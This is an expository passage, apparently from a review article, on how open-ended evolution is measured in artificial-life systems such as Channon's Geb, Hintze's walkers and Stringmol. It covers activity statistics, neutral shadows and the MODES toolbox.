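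Channon's third objection is the most serious, and it applies to both models. Diversity rose in the Urmodels because some squares were still empty, and it would have stopped rising at 65,536 genotypes at most. But the fossil result is open to the same objection, because it is disputed whether the Earth's diversity has a ceiling, so any reason this gives to dismiss the Urmodels is also a reason to be less confident about the biosphere.

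### Attempts to break a stricter test

Channon later strengthened the test by using component-normalised activity, which is a component's activity minus what it would have had under random selection. In *Validation of evolutionary activity metrics for long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2005), Stout and Spector thought nobody had tried hard enough to show that the statistics exclude systems plainly unlike life. They tried to "break" the scheme by getting such a system into class 3.

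Channon describes three groups of experiments. In the first, populations changed only by genetic drift, meaning random changes in how common each gene is. In the second, populations evolved under a fixed fitness function, the rule that scores each individual. In the third, the fitness function changed at regular intervals, first with simple functions and then with more complex "factored" ones. None of these systems reached class 3.

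Stout and Spector explained the failures by a trade-off between innovation and persistence. If a simple goal stays the same, the population tends to reach it, and further innovation then brings no benefit. If the goal keeps changing, the population has to keep innovating, but its old adaptations become useless and disappear, along with their accumulated activity. To pass, a system needs goals that always require something new without making earlier improvements worthless. Stout and Spector doubted that any simple, "uninteresting" fitness function could do this.

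They also concluded that normalising each component was particularly important, because an ordinary shadow drifts away from the real population, and the growing gap between them can look like adaptation.

This is good evidence that the stricter test is hard to game, but it covers only the systems that Stout and Spector thought of. Channon's example of novelty that would interest nobody, a world that favours ever-longer strings of ones and zeros, seems to avoid their trade-off, because a longer string is always better and the digits already gained remain useful. If such a world passed, it would do so legitimately, since its adaptations would be real and would accumulate without limit. The flaw would be that the test requires nothing more.

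*A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) shows what the stricter test can detect. It examines the Tree of Life Simulation, in which agents on a 50-by-50 grid move, eat one another and reproduce by cloning. Each agent inherits properties such as its speed, maximum energy and age at maturity. The components are particular values of these properties, such as a speed of 3.

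De Pinho and Sinapayen ran the simulation 20 times for two million steps each. Before comparison with a shadow, total activity appeared unbounded in eight runs, bounded in four and unclear in eight. After normalisation, all 20 runs failed. New activity was zero most of the time, and total and median activity fell below zero because many values stayed in use longer in the shadow than in the real population.

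The unnormalised count may have risen partly because of how it treats components that return. If every agent with a speed of 3 dies and a later mutation produces that speed again, the count resumes where it stopped. A population that moved back and forth over the same range of speeds could therefore accumulate activity without producing anything new. De Pinho and Sinapayen classified the curves by eye, and they caution that the simulation might do better if they tracked individuals or species instead. Still, the control alone accounts for the drop from eight apparent passes to none.

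The latest version of Channon's procedure also requires median activity to rise without limit, which makes the test even harder for systems with fast turnover, such as Urmodel 4, to pass. The fossil families would also fail, because their mean activity was bounded and the median of a set of non-negative values can't be more than twice the mean. Since this condition excludes the standard example of open-ended evolution, it is probably too strong to be a general definition, even if it is useful for finding simulations that accumulate lasting adaptations.

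### Hintze's walkers and Taylor's reply

Arend Hintze published a deliberately simple model in 2019 to challenge the definitions of open-endedness. Its agents start at the centre of a grid, and each follows a path set by its genome, a sequence of right, left and forward instructions. Taylor's 2020 reply, *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, explains that an agent earns points for every square it crosses, but a square is worth less to each agent when more of them cross it. Evolution therefore favours paths that other agents don't take, much as Urmodel 2 favours unusual genotypes.

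Hintze measured complexity by compressing each genome with ordinary software and recording the compressed size, which grew exponentially. To measure diversity, Hintze took one random genome from each run and counted the edits needed to turn one into another, and this number also grew. Hintze claimed that the model met all the requirements for open-ended evolution proposed in several earlier papers. One of these papers, Taylor's *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015), lists five requirements, including a medium that allows practically unlimited diversity.

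Hintze conceded that the evolved behaviour was underwhelming, and concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity properly instead of pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. Open-endedness might then follow naturally.

Both of Hintze's measures depend heavily on genome length. A genome written in three symbols can hold only a limited amount of information per symbol, so exponential growth in compressed size requires exponentially longer genomes. Two long genomes also usually differ in more places than two short ones, regardless of how the agents behave. A longer genome is just a longer walk, which probably crosses more squares and earns more points, so the model resembles the world of ever-longer strings.

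*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) gives an even simpler example. Suppose a system counts as open-ended if it will always go on to reach a state more complex than its present one. A program that prints every possible string in order then qualifies under several measures of complexity, including the length of a string's shortest description. The paper also gives a stronger definition that rules out large drops in complexity. That should exclude the program, which keeps returning to simple strings such as a one followed by zeros.

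Taylor thought that Hintze had misread some of the 2015 requirements, but mainly argued that reaching a certain level of complexity and continuing to innovate are different goals. Tierra prompted research on open-endedness because it stopped innovating, not because its early programs lacked complexity. A better definition of complexity would help describe those programs, but it wouldn't explain why the innovation stopped.

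Taylor distinguishes exploratory novelty, which is roughly more of the same, from expansive and transformational novelty, which are more fundamental. An open-ended system has to keep exploring the forms available to it and also find what Taylor calls "door-opening states", which make new forms available. Hintze's model can only explore. An agent's score depends on where other agents go, so there is always some reason to try a different path. But Hintze fixed the scoring rule, the way genomes mutate and the meaning of every instruction. The grid also has no physics that could give a sequence of turns a new effect, so the model will produce only walks, however long it runs.

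*Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, a 2025 overview, also does not count continual variation within a predetermined space as open-ended. It acknowledges that this standard makes open-endedness extremely hard to achieve, because each innovation enlarges the space, but exploring the larger space then counts only as variation, so the system must keep producing innovations.

Hintze's challenge still exposes a weakness in using lists of requirements as tests. Even if every requirement on a list is necessary, a system that meets them all may lack something nobody thought to include. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) observes that researchers seem to agree on which systems are not open-ended, but that later evidence has forced them to refine each requirement they proposed. Maley made such a refinement after Urmodel 3, and Taylor's reply does something similar by clarifying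 that exploration is not enough.

Hintze's figures were accurate, as was Maley's count of genotypes. The genomes did become harder to compress, and they did diverge. But the measures don't distinguish a longer walk from a new kind of behaviour, and no shadow would correct that. Taylor's distinction identifies what is missing, but applying it requires someone to judge which forms were already available. Channon therefore advises researchers to examine the evolved artifacts and behaviours as well as the statistics, since a mismatch could reveal a flaw in the test.

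## Geb: the artificial system that passed

Alastair Channon's world Geb is the only artificial system to have passed the stricter version of the activity test. But its inhabitants soon became too complicated for anyone to work out what they were doing, unlike Maley's parasites and Hintze's walkers, whose behavior is easy to see but not very interesting.

### A world of agents and nothing else

Geb is a grid of 20 by 20 squares whose opposite edges join. Each square holds at most one agent, so the population can't exceed 400. Each agent has a neural network (a set of simple connected units called neurons) whose outputs control five actions: mating with the agent in front, killing it, turning left, turning right and moving forward. The network's inputs come from the outputs of other agents' networks in the surrounding area of seven by seven squares.

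Geb has no food and no score. An agent dies only when another agent kills it or when a newborn takes its square. Channon calls this biotic selection, because every difference in survival comes from what agents do to one another. The networks that control these actions evolve, so the conditions for survival change with them. A species that becomes common changes what its rivals have to cope with, and Channon hoped this feedback would keep evolution going.

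Every run starts with an agent in each square, and each agent has a single-bit genotype. When two agents mate, the child's genotype combines theirs, with one bit flipped, and can be slightly longer or shorter. The program reads developmental rules from the genotype and uses them to grow the agent's network, up to a limit of 20 neurons. Each neuron has a label made of bits. A rule applies to neurons whose labels begin with a particular pattern, and replaces each with up to two newly labeled neurons. Six more bits in the rule determine the wiring. If several rules match a neuron, the program uses the most specific one. A long genotype contains many rules that could never apply, and the program discards these when the agent is born.

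### Counting parts of rules

To apply the activity statistics, Channon had to choose what to count as a component. Whole genotypes were unsuitable because many mutations in Geb have no effect, yet each would have counted as a new component. Developmental rules were better, as long as the count excluded those that the program discards at birth, which no agent uses.

Channon first tried counting whole rules, but the labels that a rule gives to new neurons often contain spare bits, which can mutate harmlessly. He therefore settled on a smaller component, made up of the pattern that a rule matches and its six wiring bits. A mutation in the pattern usually stops the rule from being used, and one in the wiring usually damages the network, so a component that lasts is probably useful.

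This choice also determined which class Geb could reach. With at most 20 neurons, an agent can use only a limited number of rules, and a world of 400 agents has little room for more than two species. The diversity of components therefore had to be bounded, so Geb could pass only if mean activity kept rising. Channon added bounded diversity with rising mean activity to the table as class 3b, added class 3c, in which both rise, and renamed the original class 3 as 3a.

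The number of components in Geb therefore stays within a limit while the components get older, which is the reverse of the pattern in the fossil record. This makes sense because the components resemble genes, and useful genes can last for a very long time. Humans, for example, share many genes with flies and even with plants.

### The first pass

Channon reported the first pass in 2001, from a set of twenty runs. The paper describes a typical run of six million steps, during which agents reproduced more than 580 million times. Recording the components at every step would have taken too much computing time, so the program took a snapshot every thousand steps. It ignored any component that had been missing from the previous snapshot. A neutral shadow ran alongside, as one had for Echo.

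Bedau and colleagues' method for setting the band for new activity gave a crossing point of about 142,000. By the end of the run, however, components in the shadow often reached that age by luck, so Channon raised the band to between 280,000 and 320,000. In the last million steps, less than 3.5% of the shadow's activity values were above the lower limit, while about 27% of Geb's were above the upper one. The higher band made the test harder to pass, especially early in the run, when few components could have been old enough to reach it.

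New activity was still positive and much higher than in the shadow. Total and mean activity rose quickly, and diversity stayed bounded, so Geb belonged in class 3b.

Three of the twenty runs failed. In two, the population crashed to the minimum of 20 agents that Channon had set to prevent extinction. Selection was then effectively random, and useful components disappeared. In the third, a mutation spread through the only remaining species and made its members turn and attack without reproducing. When Channon introduced a few agents from other runs, they quickly displaced this species. Channon concluded that the world was too small to hold a rival species that could have taken over.

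### Two objections from Geb's own builder

After Geb passed the test, Channon looked for weaknesses in the test and found two. One was that the shadow drifts away from Geb. They start out identical, but after millions of steps they contain quite different components. Those in Geb are probably more closely related to one another, so a mutation in Geb is more likely to turn one successful component into another. The shadow then shows the effect of random selection on a different population, which may not match the effect it would have had on Geb's.

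The other weakness was the use of the mean. Suppose a population always has ten components. One has existed from the start, and evolution replaces the other nine so often that none gets older than 100 steps. After a million steps, mean activity is at least 100,000, and it keeps rising as long as the old component survives. The median, the middle value when the components are ordered by activity, never exceeds 100. Channon argued that the test should also require the median to rise without limit, because the median reflects typical components.

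Median activity rose in Geb, but it also rose in the shadow, and the difference appeared to be bounded. By this standard Geb would have failed. Channon replied that a drifting shadow makes a negative result as untrustworthy as a positive one, and wrote that the results were not conclusive.

### Resetting the shadow

Channon (2003), in *Improving and still passing the ALife test*, presented a revised method that deals with both objections. After each snapshot, the program replaces the shadow's population and activity history with copies of Geb's. Geb then runs for another thousand steps under its usual selection, while the shadow runs under random selection. At the next snapshot, the program compares the components that each still contains and resets the shadow again. The shadow therefore never drifts for more than a thousand steps.

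The interval has to be long enough for chance to have an effect, because an important rule usually has several copies in each genotype and can survive a period of random selection. The shadow often lost even the components with the highest activity, and Channon took this as evidence that a thousand steps was long enough.

The program compares the two populations one component at a time:

Δᵢᴺ(t) = Δᵢᴿ(t) − Δᵢˢ(t)

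Δᵢᴿ(t) is 1 if component i is in the real population at snapshot t, and 0 otherwise. Δᵢˢ(t) is the same for the shadow. The component-normalised activity aᵢᴺ(t) is the sum of Δᵢᴿ − Δᵢˢ over the snapshots up to t if the real population contains the component at t, and zero otherwise. The sum rises by 1 at each snapshot where only the real population has the component, falls by 1 where only the shadow has it, and otherwise stays the same.

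Suppose a run has five snapshots and three components:

| Component | Snapshots with it in the real population | Snapshots with it in the shadow | Raw activity at snapshot 5 | Normalised activity at snapshot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Y | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Z | 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | −2 |

X and Y have the same raw activity, but random selection would have kept Y just as well, so Y gets no credit for lasting. Z arose twice by mutation in the shadow before it appeared in the real population, and the two points it lost then still count against it. Normalisation reduces total activity from 12 to 1 and the median from 5 to 0.

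Channon also needed a new threshold for new activity. If a component doesn't affect survival, the real run and the shadow are interchangeable for that component, so its normalised activity is as likely to be positive as negative. The lowest value in a run therefore shows roughly how far chance can move a component, and Channon set the threshold at the same distance above zero. In the example, the lowest value is −2, so the threshold is 2. X reaches it at snapshot 4 and counts as new only at that snapshot. New activity there is X's activity divided by the number of components in the real population, or 2/3.

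The threshold isn't completely safe, because chance may raise one useless component further than it lowers any other. Channon left some margin by using a threshold of 30 for every run, although the lowest value in a run was usually about −10.

### The second pass

Channon ran Geb another twenty times with the revised method. In the typical run, normalised total, mean and median activity all rose without levelling off, and new activity was positive. Geb was again in class 3b and this time met the stricter condition on median activity. Three of the twenty runs effectively ended in extinction, and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

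Channon again attributed these failures to the small population, and a larger world would probably make them rarer. Across both sets, eight of 40 runs ended in extinction or stagnation. If a population has some chance of dying out in every million steps, and that chance doesn't shrink, it will almost certainly die out eventually. Geb's activity is therefore "unbounded" only in the sense that it grows without any visible limit while its population survives.

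Channon considered whether Geb might have passed merely because its genotypes can grow without limit. If survival in Geb were random, the system would be equivalent to its own shadow, so its normalised activity would fluctuate around zero however long the genotypes became. A population that kept swapping components for others that do the same job would not pass either, because a component's activity no longer counts once the component is gone.

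That second argument works if all the components are being swapped, but it could fail for a mixed population. Suppose Geb kept slightly more than half of its components forever, while the rest kept changing into equivalent variants. The permanent components would make the median rise. Selection would protect the working variants while they were in use, so some could reach the threshold and keep new activity positive. The population would then qualify for class 3b without evolving any new function. This is somewhat plausible because Channon observed in 2001 that the groups of interchangeable components grew larger over time. The statistics cannot show how much of Geb's new activity came from such variants.

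### Behaviour that nobody could follow

Early in a run, an observer can settle the matter by watching what the agents do. For the first ten or twenty thousand steps after genotypes become long enough to contain a rule, very simple strategies dominate, such as always going forward and killing. Then, in every run Channon had observed, the same kind of species took over. Its members turn in circles while trying to mate and kill at the same time. They use signals from their neighbours' networks to keep one another moving, which makes them hard to attack. They also mate with a victim just before killing it, and the child usually appears on the far side of the victim, out of the killer's path.

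The success of this species leaves empty squares, and other agents evolve in them. Channon examined one of these "rebels" and found that its network detected the signals that the circling agents use to keep one another going. The rebel turned towards the source of the signals, then tried to kill and reproduce.

Most rebels had more complicated networks, many of which Channon could not understand in detail. Later shifts in the numbers of agents killing and reproducing suggested new species, but Channon could say only that these were similar to the earlier ones and yet different. By 2006, Channon described it as "impossible in practice" to understand or even identify new behaviours as they emerged.

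Geb's statistics are good evidence that selection preserved parts of developmental rules for longer than chance would have, and that new parts kept joining them. The most important qualification to this result is that the statistics can't show whether those parts produced what an observer would recognise as a new kind of behaviour. With five actions and 20 neurons, Geb's agents might have spent millions of steps refining the same few ways of circling and fighting. They might also have developed elaborate forms of signalling, since their networks can exchange signals that trigger no action.

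Channon suggested giving agents evolving bodies so that people could interpret their behaviour from how the parts move. Taylor and colleagues report that at the 2015 York workshop, Channon listed a long evolutionary sequence of behaviours or artifacts as a milestone that nobody had conclusively observed. This milestone was still on Channon's list of open challenges in 2024.

### One builder and one test

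The same person built Geb, revised the test and reported that Geb had passed. The revision also changed the most important result. Normalised median activity had appeared bounded under the old method but rose under the new one.

There are reasons not to be too suspicious. Channon proposed both shadow resetting and the median in 2001, before publishing any results from the revised test, and requiring the median to rise made the test harder. Drift is also a real flaw in the original method, whatever its effect on Geb. Stout and Spector, who had no part in building Geb, later found that the revision helped the test withstand their attempts to break it. But they were checking whether unlifelike systems would pass, so their results don't confirm that Geb's pass was correct.

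No other group appears to have published a re-run of Geb, although Channon made the software free for research. The original forty runs took about three years of processor time on a 1 GHz machine, which would be a modest amount of computing today. A replication could also try a different component, or check how many of the new components are just variants of old rules.

There is also no second system to compare Geb with on the revised test. Taylor and colleagues knew of one other artificial system that had passed the original test, a computational ecosystem that Pichler described between 2007 and 2009, but as far as they knew, nobody had applied the revised test to it. Channon wrote in 2006 that certainty would require applying the test to a range of systems.

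### Channon's five steps

In 2024, Channon combined these methods into a test of whether a system keeps producing interesting new kinds of entities and interactions, the first type of open-endedness on the Tokyo list.

| Step | What the researcher does | Artificial systems that had succeeded by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks whether raw total activity keeps rising | Geb and Pichler's ecosystem |
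| 2 | Runs a resetting shadow and normalises each component's activity | (No pass mark) |
| 3 | Checks that new activity stays positive and that normalised total and median activity keep rising | Geb |
| 4 | Raises the system's physical limits and checks whether diversity and complexity rise too | Geb |
| 5 | Measures how fast complexity grows as the limits rise | Geb, but very slowly |

The first step takes little work because it needs no shadow, and a system that fails it can go no further. The second step needs the shadow because a filter that only required components to persist would also let through those that persisted by luck.

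The fourth step tests for David Ackley's indefinite scalability, which means that whenever a system reaches a ceiling, raising its physical limits should allow a higher one. The researcher raises a limit, such as the size of the world, waits for a new ceiling, and repeats. Because nobody can repeat this forever, Channon recommends reporting how far the limits had been raised when the experiment ended.

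Channon, in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, tried this by varying two limits: the length of the world's sides (10, 20, 40 and 80) and the number of neurons an agent may have (20, 40, 80 and 160). Channon ran each combination 20 times and measured complexity as the largest number of different active genes in any one agent, with active genes defined as before.

Raising either limit alone soon stopped helping, but when Channon raised both together, complexity kept increasing. If L is the world length and M the neuron limit, the curves that Channon fitted depend on

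softmin(log L, log M) = −log(1/L + 1/M) = log(LM / (L + M)),

which is a smooth version of the smaller of the two logarithms. If M grows while L stays fixed, the expression approaches log L and goes no higher. If both grow, it has no ceiling. Channon concluded that only time and computer memory limit Geb's complexity and diversity, and moved Geb from class 3b to 3c.

Channon argued that this pattern rules out two less interesting explanations. If extra neurons merely let useless genes accumulate, raising the neuron limit alone should have been enough. If a larger population merely gave more chances of finding an unusually complex agent, enlarging the world alone should have been enough.

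However, the two effects could work together. If agents become steadily rarer as complexity increases, the highest complexity in a random sample tends to grow with the logarithm of the sample's size. A limit on neurons could cap that complexity. Raising only one limit would then soon stop increasing the maximum, while raising both would produce logarithmic growth, even if selection did not favour complexity. Measuring the most complex agent in a population of the same size where selection is random would help to separate these explanations.

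Whatever its cause, the growth is extremely slow. When the neuron limit is twice the world length, Channon's formula for the number of active genes in the most complex agent is about

10.17 + 1.87 × log₂ s,

where s is the neuron limit divided by 20. The largest worlds that Channon ran have s = 8, which gives about 16 genes. Making both limits a million times larger would allow 6.4 quadrillion agents, and the formula gives only 53 genes. Humans, mice and the small worm *C. elegans* each have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. To reach that number, someone would have to double both of Geb's limits more than 10,000 times. Channon therefore regards faster growth in complexity as the grand challenge for this type of open-endedness.

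### The procedure on another system

De Pinho and Sinapayen applied the first three steps to the Tree of Life Simulation themselves, though Channon advised them on the analysis. The procedure would have allowed them to stop testing the four runs with bounded raw activity, but they normalised all 20 runs, and all 20 failed after normalisation.

De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that normalised activity became negative because random selection allows more diversity, so that most components exist only in the shadow. This can't be the whole explanation, since the totals include only components in the real population at the time. A component must therefore have lost points while absent from the real population and then returned, like Z in the example above.

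Such returns are likely in this simulation. Half of all offspring are mutants, and each of a mutant's traits has a 60% chance of changing, so a given trait changes in about 30% of births. In Geb, where a component is a particular string of bits and mutation flips a single bit per birth, the same component probably returns less often.

Large negative values also raise the threshold for new activity, which depends on the lowest value in the run. In the run that de Pinho and Sinapayen present as typical, the median fell to around −80, so a component would have needed an activity of at least 80 to count as new. This may partly explain why new activity was almost always zero. Even without this effect, the simulation would have failed on total and median activity.

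The choice of components may matter more. An agent in the simulation can eat another only if one of its sensors detects the other's speed, maximum energy or some other property. Each sensor covers a narrow range of values, so prey could escape by evolving out of that range, and predators could respond by evolving new sensors. Channon wanted this kind of feedback in Geb. The sensors are heritable, but de Pinho and Sinapayen did not count them as components. Their result is good evidence that the simulation doesn't accumulate lasting values of speed, energy or lifespan, but their measurements could have missed an arms race in the sensors.

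De Pinho and Sinapayen recommend a more systematic method than judging curves by eye. Judging by eye hardly affects their main result, because a fall in activity below zero is clear-cut, but it does affect the eight runs in which raw activity was unclear. Channon had also judged Geb's activity from plots.

The alternative is to fit curves to the data, as suggested at York. Taylor and colleagues cite a long-running laboratory experiment on the bacterium *E. coli*, in which a curve with no ceiling best described the rise in fitness. *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System* (2024) applies the same approach to 100 runs of a simple model of replicating entities, and finds that unbounded growth is a significantly better fit for the complexity of individual entities. The comparison covers only times 100 to 2,000, so growth could still stop later. Curve fitting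 still helps when people disagree about an unclear curve, because anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation.

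## Stringmol: the argument that no fixed measure can follow an open-ended system

Channon's procedure requires a researcher to choose components and statistics in advance and keep them for the whole run. *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2023) argued that no such choice can stay adequate, because an open-ended system will eventually do things that its observers' model doesn't cover. Stepney and Hickinbotham, who wrote the paper, thought researchers should focus on the mechanisms behind open-endedness instead of simply trying to quantify it. Their evidence came from Stringmol, an artificial chemistry whose molecules are short programs that copy one another.

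### Programs that copy their partners

A Stringmol molecule is a string of symbols, each an instruction. Seven of the 33 instructions do something, such as copying a symbol or cutting a string. The other 26 do nothing when they run, but they help determine which strings bind together. When two strings bind, the program on one of them starts to run, one instruction per time step. The original replicator, which the researchers wrote by hand, has 65 symbols. It copies its partner symbol by symbol, with occasional errors, and then cuts the copy free. Strings also decay at random, so a type of string survives only if other strings keep copying it.

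A Stringmol string copies the string it binds to, whereas each program in Tierra copied itself. A string that has lost its copying code can therefore still multiply as a parasite if it binds to one that has kept it. Parasites are usually shorter than replicators, so they take less time to copy. In early versions of Stringmol, where any string could meet any other, they drove the whole population to extinction.

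In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (2021), Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg placed the strings on a grid of 12,500 cells and let them react only with their neighbours. They started each of 20 runs with 100 copies of the original replicator. Twelve populations died out, and eight were still alive after two million steps. The 2023 paper analyses eight long runs of this spatial version, apparently the eight that survived.

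### What the summary curves left out

Stepney and Hickinbotham began with measures that could apply to many systems. According to Channon and colleagues, the main one was Droop and Hickinbotham's measure of non-neutral evolutionary activity. Stepney and Hickinbotham then developed measures for Stringmol alone.

The summary curves from 2021 show why general measures were not enough. The population and the number of different strings generally rose, so the strings seemed to be getting better at reproducing. Strings became shorter at first in seven of the eight runs, but reactions hardly got any faster, and in the second half of most runs both length and reaction time increased. This does not fit the obvious explanation for the improvement, which is that the strings had become shorter and quicker to copy.

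To find the cause, Hickinbotham and colleagues followed the most common reactions instruction by instruction. In one run they found this sequence:

| Time step | What the dominant replicator does | Steps to copy another of its kind | What happens to a typical parasite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of run | Copies whatever it binds to | 230 | Replicator copies it |
| 600,000 | Rewrites its own code before copying its partner | 183 | Replicator copies it |
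| 680,000 | Also checks that its partner can hand control back | 262 | Replicator holds it but doesn't copy it |
| 1,500,000 | Makes two further checks | 224 | Replicator holds it but doesn't copy it |

In what the researchers called self-scan, a program rewrites its own code before copying another string. This takes extra time and normally leaves the code unchanged. It helps only when parasites are present. Suppose a replicator has 60 symbols, a parasite has 20, and copying takes one pass through a loop per symbol. Copying the parasite then takes a third as long as copying the replicator. If the program first rewrites its own 60 symbols, the totals become 80 passes for the parasite and 120 for the replicator. Copying the parasite now takes two-thirds as long, so the parasite loses much of its advantage.

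In the check that appeared by step 680,000, a replicator passes control to its partner and copies it only if the partner passes control back. Most short parasites lacked the code for this, but new parasites soon evolved from the replicators and inherited the code. By step 1,500,000, the replicators had added more checks, the grid was full, and only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic. With parasites rare, the defences became much less useful. The replicators became shorter again, and parasites returned.

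The evolutionary process changed too. Self-scan uses the error-prone copying instruction, so it roughly doubled the rate of single-symbol mutations. The researchers had programmed only single-symbol errors, but strings also began to cut and join in the wrong places, which rearranged whole sections of code.

Nobody could have counted password checks at the start, because nobody knew they would evolve. In *What is a Parasite?* (2021), Stepney and Hickinbotham explain that researchers can often define such a property only after seeing an example of it. The pair had first sorted strings into replicators, parasites and others, but a string could be a parasite with one partner and a replicator with another. They therefore began to classify reactions, and later networks of reactions. Under the new definition, P is parasitic on R if R replicates P and P does not replicate R. To test this, they ran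 the two strings together both ways round, with mutation switched off.

Even that definition leaves things out. Late in the same run, a string called BBB reacted with the dominant replicator, ZAA. The reaction cut ZAA down to Z and joined the severed piece to the front of a copy of BBB, producing AABBB. Neither original string was copied exactly, so a count of replications would not have included the reaction. But Z could then copy BBB, so BBB had helped create its own host.

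### Three kinds of novelty

*Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner, Stepney and colleagues, 2016) defines the terms used in the argument against fixed measures. It defines novelty relative to a model, which describes the kinds of things in a system and how they behave, and a meta-model, which supplies the concepts for building the model. It compares the meta-model to the key of a map, which lists the symbols the map may use.

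- **Variation** is novelty within the model. A finch's beak gets longer, or one version of a gene replaces another.
- **Innovation** is novelty that changes the model. A new species joins an ecosystem, or a new product enters an economy.
- **Emergence** is novelty that changes the meta-model. Single cells form the first multicellular organism, so a description that had only cells now needs the concept of an organism made of cells.

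Only the first case of a new level counts as emergence. Once the meta-model includes multicellular organisms, the next new kind of multicellular organism is an innovation. Later work renamed emergence "transformation". The three categories correspond closely to the exploratory, expansive and transformational novelty in Taylor's reply to Hintze.

Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended if it can continually produce innovations or emergent novelties. They exclude variation because any changing system produces it. A moving car is always changing, for example, but its parts and their arrangement stay the same. In *Innovation, Variation, and Emergence in an Automata Chemistry*, Stepney and Hickinbotham (2020) found variation, innovation and emergence in Stringmol. The strings could exploit some of the new features, while others were apparent only to an outside observer.

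The same event can fall into different categories under different models. If a species dies out, a researcher may remove it from the model, which makes the extinction an innovation, or keep it with a population of zero, which makes the extinction a variation. A researcher must therefore state the model before claiming to have seen an innovation.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises, the last of which is usually implicit:

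1. Every measure of open-endedness depends on a model of the system.
2. An open-ended system eventually moves outside any such model.
3. A measure fails once the system has moved outside the model on which it depends.

It follows that every fixed measure eventually fails.

The first premise is hard to dispute. To use activity statistics, a researcher must define what a component is, and Bedau and colleagues had conceded that the statistics directly count only the kinds chosen beforehand. More general measures also make assumptions. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* proposes a metric based on attractors, the states or cycles of states into which a system settles. The metric applies to any dynamical system with discrete states, but a researcher must still specify those states and accept new attractors as the relevant novelty.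 But measures differ greatly in how much they assume, and the first premise doesn't show that they are all equally fragile.

The second premise is nearly true by definition if it refers to the model researchers currently use, because an open-ended system keeps producing innovations, and innovations are changes that the current model can't describe. But the argument requires the premise to cover every possible model, and for simulations this is false. Stringmol's code specifies every instruction, every possible string and every binding rule, so no run can leave that model. Banzhaf and colleagues avoid this difficulty by distinguishing the engineering model used to write a program from the scientific model built by watching it run. Only the scientific model has to change when self-scan appears. The premise therefore holds for models of what a system has been seen to do, but not for complete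 descriptions of what it could do, which are usually too broad to show what is interesting.

Finite resources also weaken the claim that an open-ended system will eventually outgrow any fixed measure. Banzhaf and colleagues point out that if each entity consists of m entities from the level below, an entity at level k contains mᵏ basic parts. If groups of ten strings formed larger wholes in Stringmol, and groups of ten wholes formed still larger ones, a level-four entity would contain 10,000 strings, and the grid would have room for only one. They therefore distinguish theoretical open-endedness, which never ends, from effective open-endedness, which produces enough new things for the purpose at hand. A fixed measure might work for the whole life of an effectively open-ended system. Stringmol outgrew several models in two million steps, but its eight runs can't establish that it would outgrow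 every model.

The third premise is the weakest because "fails" can mean several things. The count of strings in Stringmol stayed accurate. It was also useful, because when the population grew without faster copying, the researchers could tell that they were missing something. A broad measure may still show that a system is changing after it no longer shows how.

Other measures fail more seriously, because a change in the system makes them misleading. The neutral shadow may be one. It is supposed to mutate at the same rate as the real system, but self-scan roughly doubled that rate in Stringmol. A shadow that kept the original rate would no longer isolate the effect of selection, and a researcher might not notice.

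So the argument supports a narrower conclusion, that researchers can't rely on a measure they never revise to recognise every important novelty. This doesn't rule out measurement, and Stepney and Hickinbotham don't claim that it does. They recommend starting with generic measures and then moving to specific ones. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) makes a similar point formally. It calls a process open-ended if an individual's set of propositions about what is possible keeps growing, and says that the individual must revise or replace any theory that becomes inconsistent with the larger set. This definition doesn't imply that all the old propositions become useless. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) suggests building models in languages that can modify themselves, which would automate some of the revision.

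Revising a measure to suit one system creates problems. Researchers can't use a measure of password checks to compare Stringmol with Geb, and if they design a measure after studying a run, they will naturally find what they already saw in that run. They can reduce the second problem by testing the measure on other runs. Hickinbotham and colleagues found self-scan and some form of check on the partner in all eight surviving populations, so these features weren't peculiar to one run. Researchers also have to understand a system well enough to notice when a measure needs revision. They could trace every instruction in Stringmol, but even Channon couldn't work out what many of the agents in Geb were doing.

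### The MODES toolbox

Other researchers have tried to make fixed measures more useful by limiting what they are meant to show. *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), by Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, treats open-endedness as a matter of degree and measures four hallmarks separately. MODES stands for Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems. Its main purpose is to let researchers change one feature of a system and see which hallmarks are affected.

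A persistence filter first removes short-lived mutants. The program gives every individual alive at a given time a lineage label, which its descendants inherit. After t generations, the program keeps only the original individuals that still have living descendants. This is easier than running a neutral shadow, which requires the researcher to find every point in the program where selection acts.

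Dolson and colleagues also recommend reducing each genome to its meaningful sites. The program disables each site in turn and keeps those whose loss lowers fitness. This prevents harmless mutations from being counted as new components, but it can miss sites that matter only in combination.

Suppose components A and B passed the filter last time, C passed at some earlier time, and B, C and D pass now. B makes up half of the current set, and C and D a quarter each. B, C and D have 8, 11 and 9 meaningful sites respectively.

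| Metric | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Number of components that pass now but did not pass last time | 2 (C and D) |
| Novelty | Number of components that pass now and have never passed before | 1 (D) |
| Complexity | Largest number of meaningful sites in any component that passes | 11 |
| Ecology | Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each component's share | 1.5 |

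Comparing change with novelty shows whether a population is returning to old forms. If the population alternates between the same two genotypes, change stays positive but novelty falls to zero. Ecology rises when there are more components or when their shares become more equal.

The change metric also helps detect the mixed populations that could pass Channon's test without evolving any new function, because change is low when most components stay the same.

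### The validation experiments

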